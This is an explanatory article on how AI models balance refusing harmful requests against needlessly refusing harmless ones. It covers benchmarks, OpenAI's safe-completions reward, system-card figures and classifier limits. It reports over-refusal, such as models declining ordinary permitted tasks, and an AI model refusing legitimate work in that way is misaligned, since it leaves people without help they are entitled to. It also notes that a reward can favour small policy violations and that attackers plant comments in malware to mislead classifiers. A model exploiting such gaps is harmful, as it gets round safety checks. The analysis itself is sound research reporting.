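Some years earlier, researchers had noticed the opposite error, refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. In 2023 Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, which includes 250 handwritten requests of this kind. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) lists four later tests. Two of them, OR-Bench with 1,319 requests and PHTest with 3,269, are much larger because language models wrote the requests. A model can get a perfect score on such requests by never refusing anything, so the score alone is weak evidence of safety.

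*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both kinds of error in 21 open-weight models, using XSTest, OR-Bench and two other tests. The table gives some of the OR-Bench results.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

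Across all 21 models, the two error rates were almost uncorrelated. A sample this small can't rule out a moderate link, but Airavata shows that a model can refuse many requests and still be unsafe, and Qwen shows that a model can do well on both measures. Most of these models are small and fairly old, so their error rates are a poor guide to current products.

Al Hasan and Biswas think models that refuse too much are reacting to superficial signs of risk. For example, Llama-3-8B declined to help set up a website for debatable content with a focus on free speech. This only partly explains the refusals the student defenders received, since most of the refused requests contained no attack terms.

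### How safe-completions work

OpenAI calls its new method safe-completions. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes it as part of a wider shift in research from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives. OpenAI's method still has two steps, but both now concern the content of the answer.

First, an existing model receives a request together with OpenAI's written policy for that kind of risk. It reasons about the policy and chooses one of three responses. If the request is harmless, it answers in full. If the subject is restricted but not forbidden, it gives general guidance without working details. If it can't safely help even in part, it declines, gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives. Another model discards any unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains a new model on the remaining examples with the policy text removed from the requests, so it learns to apply the policy without seeing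 it.

In the second step, the new model practises on safety-related requests, and automated graders give each answer two scores between 0 and 1. The safety score, *s*, is 1 if the answer follows the policy completely, 0 if it clearly or severely breaks it, and somewhere in between for minor violations. The helpfulness score, *h*, is high if the answer does what the user asked or helps in another way, for instance with a good alternative. The reward is the product of the two:

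*r* = *h* × *s*

The scores in this table are invented.

| Answer to a risky request | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete working instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General explanation with a safe alternative | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| The same explanation with one detail too many | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

If OpenAI added the scores instead, the complete instructions would earn 1.0 and the bare refusal 1.1, so training would only slightly favor the refusal. Multiplying the scores removes the reward for a seriously unsafe answer, however helpful it is. It also rewards safe help more than a bare refusal.

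But the last row scores slightly higher than the safe answer above it. OpenAI describes its aim as maximizing helpfulness while "strictly adhering to safety-policy constraints", but this formula is less strict, because a minor violation can raise an answer's score if it makes the answer much more useful. How often this happens depends on how harshly the graders score small violations.

OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit behaviour. Under the old policy, the model refused any request that sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or that closely resembled such a request. The new policy treats an answer as unsafe if it would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, the model may give a broad overview of how thieves commonly steal cars, but not a practical guide. Stated intent still matters, so the model should refuse even a general question from someone who says they plan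 to hurt people.

### What OpenAI's experiments found

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related requests from real ChatGPT use. About two thirds concerned illicit behaviour, a category that includes cybersecurity and biological risks. Each model answered every request four times, and automated graders judged the answers.

In a controlled experiment, the researchers trained two otherwise similar models, one with refusal training and one with safe-completions. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the first major OpenAI model to use the new method. The graders scored only safe answers for helpfulness, on a scale from 1 to 4.

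| Requests | Measure | Controlled experiment: effect of safe-completions | GPT-5 Thinking compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use | Safety | Higher | 9 percentage points higher |
| Dual-use | Helpfulness | Slightly higher | Higher |
| Malicious | Safety | About the same | 10 percentage points higher |
| Malicious | Helpfulness | More than 1 point higher | Higher |
| Harmless | Safety | About the same | Higher |
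| Harmless | Helpfulness | Slightly higher | Higher |

The controlled experiment is better evidence than the comparison between GPT-5 Thinking and o3, because those models also differ in design, data and general ability. The experiment supports OpenAI's main claim about dual-use requests, although the gain in helpfulness was small. It can't separate the effects of the new reward and the new example answers, because OpenAI changed both.

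The large gain in helpfulness on malicious requests mostly reflects better refusals, so it doesn't mean that the model helped criminals. A bare refusal scores 1, a safe answer that explains the risks scores 2, and one that offers a useful alternative scores 3. Some of the people behind these requests may also have been honest. The researchers say their automated intent classifier leaned towards caution and labelled some arguably dual-use requests as malicious. They give a request to exploit a software flaw as an example of one whose intent is hard to judge.

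However, in the controlled experiment, the safe-completions model was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. The researchers think these extra failures were probably minor. That would fit a reward that allows small violations, though they didn't establish the cause.

Unsafe answers were also less severe on average. On 620 requests related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking. In the controlled version of this test, safety stayed the same and helpfulness rose by about half a point.

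Human reviewers compared answers to 2,000 requests on illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy, and they broadly agreed with the automated graders. In the controlled experiment, the reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completions model's answers as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completions model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%.

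OpenAI chose the requests, wrote the policy and trained the models. The paper has no separate results for cybersecurity. The two outside tests below had less favorable results.

*DUAL-Bench* (2025) tested models on requests that combine text and images. The GPT-5 models had the highest rates of safe completion, but averaged only 7.9%. These requests differ a lot from those in OpenAI's experiment, so the result mainly suggests that skill at safe completion didn't carry over well to requests with images.

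*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 sets of requests. Each set contains a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task, plus four rewordings of the ambiguous version. Like OpenAI, the researchers multiplied safety by helpfulness to get a score. GPT-5.4 had the highest average, 0.56 out of 1, compared with 0.42 across all models. A score near 1 isn't realistic, because a safe answer to a malicious request can rarely be very helpful. On the ambiguous requests alone, GPT-5.4 scored 0.63. Its lead calls for some caution, since the researchers also used GPT-5.4 to write the requests.

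Across the models tested, small changes in wording still often determined whether the answer to an ambiguous request was safe, nearly a year after OpenAI published its diagnosis.

Uppaal and colleagues want a model to help fully when the purpose is harmless and less when it is unclear. That is reasonable if users state their purpose truthfully, but a liar can claim a harmless one. OpenAI's method handles this better in principle, because a partial answer that is safe to give anyone doesn't depend on believing the user.

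### A locked file from a bought product

Suppose someone uploads an encrypted file, says it came with a washing machine they bought, and asks for help opening it. Yuan and colleagues don't report testing a request like this, but their method suggests how a model could respond without knowing whether the story is true.

Besides identifying the file and looking for an authorized way to open it, the model could give the owner other help that would be of little use to a pirate. It could explain in general terms why manufacturers encrypt such files, help work out what the owner needs from the file, find a repair manual, or draft a letter asking the maker for access.

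But general information isn't always safe. Uppaal and colleagues found that high-level answers that stayed on the risky topic were often unsafe, because they could still reveal a weak point or a useful mechanism. Answers that turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help were unsafe much less often. With the washing machine, a general discussion of weaknesses in the maker's encryption might interest an attacker more than the owner. Diagnosing the fault would probably help the owner more and the attacker less.

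This works because the owner wants a working washing machine, and opening the file is only one way to get it running. An archivist may need the contents of the file itself. That requires a complete decryption method, which a pirate could also use. In OpenAI's terms, the safe answers to the archivist's request all have a low helpfulness score, and the training can only teach the model to pick the best of them.

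The same limit applies to a security tester who needs a working exploit to confirm a flaw, and to a player who has a right to remove an abandoned game's login check. It affects malware analysts less, since they usually want an explanation.

Judging the answer instead of the person can also justify full help when the answer would do little harm even if the person's story were false. But that judgment requires information about what the method would open, which even the owner may not have.

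### What the 2026 system cards report

OpenAI described safe-completions in its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, a report on the model's abilities and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, still uses the term. It has a section called "Safe Completions" and reports a "safe completion rate".

Despite its name, that rate measures only whether OpenAI's policies allow an answer, so a bare refusal can score as well as careful partial help. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) called essentially the same measure "not unsafe". OpenAI checks separately for needless refusals and says that Astra improved on both measures over GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. The cards are good evidence that OpenAI still wants models to be both safe and helpful, but weaker evidence that it still trains them with the 2025 formula.

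The two cards give the following results for biology, from tests of the models without outside safeguards.

| Model | Severe-risk requests handled safely | Dual-use requests handled safely | Harmless requests not needlessly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 90.0% | 92.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 96.1% | 95.5% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 95.8% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 98.9% |
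| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 97.0% | 97.8% |

GPT-5.4 refused about 30% of the harmless requests, even after more than half a year of development since GPT-5. If OpenAI trained it with safe-completions, as seems likely, the method doesn't prevent over-refusal by itself. Later models did much better, and Astra improved greatly on safety but refused slightly more harmless requests than GPT-5.6 Sol.

On cybersecurity requests from real use, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.981 out of 1 for following the safety policy, up from 0.928 for GPT-5.5. The score doesn't measure how much useful help either model gave. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists newer cards, including one for a model called GPT-6 Cyber, so OpenAI's training may have changed again since September.

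### Brittle training and misplaced boundaries

Safe-completions can fix only what a model learned in training. Many of the blocks that owners and security workers complain about come from classifiers outside the model, which can fail for a different reason.

Training is brittle if a model treats two equivalent requests differently, as o3 did with the fireworks. The fix is to retrain the model with better examples or rewards. A classifier's boundary is in the wrong place if the classifier works as intended but the company has set it to block too much or too little. Anthropic's rule against scanning binaries for vulnerabilities is arguably such a case. Even a classifier that enforced the rule perfectly would block the owner of a second-hand router. Training Claude better wouldn't change that, so Anthropic would have to change the rule.

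OpenAI tightened its cyber safeguards in July 2026. It reported that those on GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on previous models. It acknowledged that this could cause trouble for harmless users, and it let them retry blocked requests on a less capable model.

Classifiers can be brittle too, since developers train them on examples. Attackers exploit this by planting comments in malware. OpenAI trains its biology classifiers separately from the main model so that the two are less likely to fail on the same requests. It also uses a faster classifier to flag the topic, then a second check to judge the generated answer. In principle, the second check should allow a careful partial answer that a check on the topic alone would block.

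Researchers can tell the two problems apart with a test that ordinary users can't run. They switch off the model's outside safeguards and try different wordings of the same request. If the answers vary a lot, the training is brittle. If the model answers consistently and the request fails only when the safeguards are on, the safeguards are the cause.

GPT-6 Astra makes the distinction harder to see. OpenAI trained it to apply a second, stricter limit on cybersecurity help to accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk. This limit rules out most dual-use work that the model would normally do. The model learned this behaviour in training, but something outside the conversation triggers it. An owner whom OpenAI wrongly considers high-risk could therefore get a refusal in the model's own words, and might reasonably conclude that Astra refuses everybody.

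OpenAI's tests of Daybreak Blue, its looser setting for vetted defenders, show how much Astra's answers depend on where the company sets the limits. On tasks that involved writing an exploit to prove that a flaw was real, Astra completed 2.4% with standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Astra could clearly do the work, and brittle training can hardly explain a gap that large.
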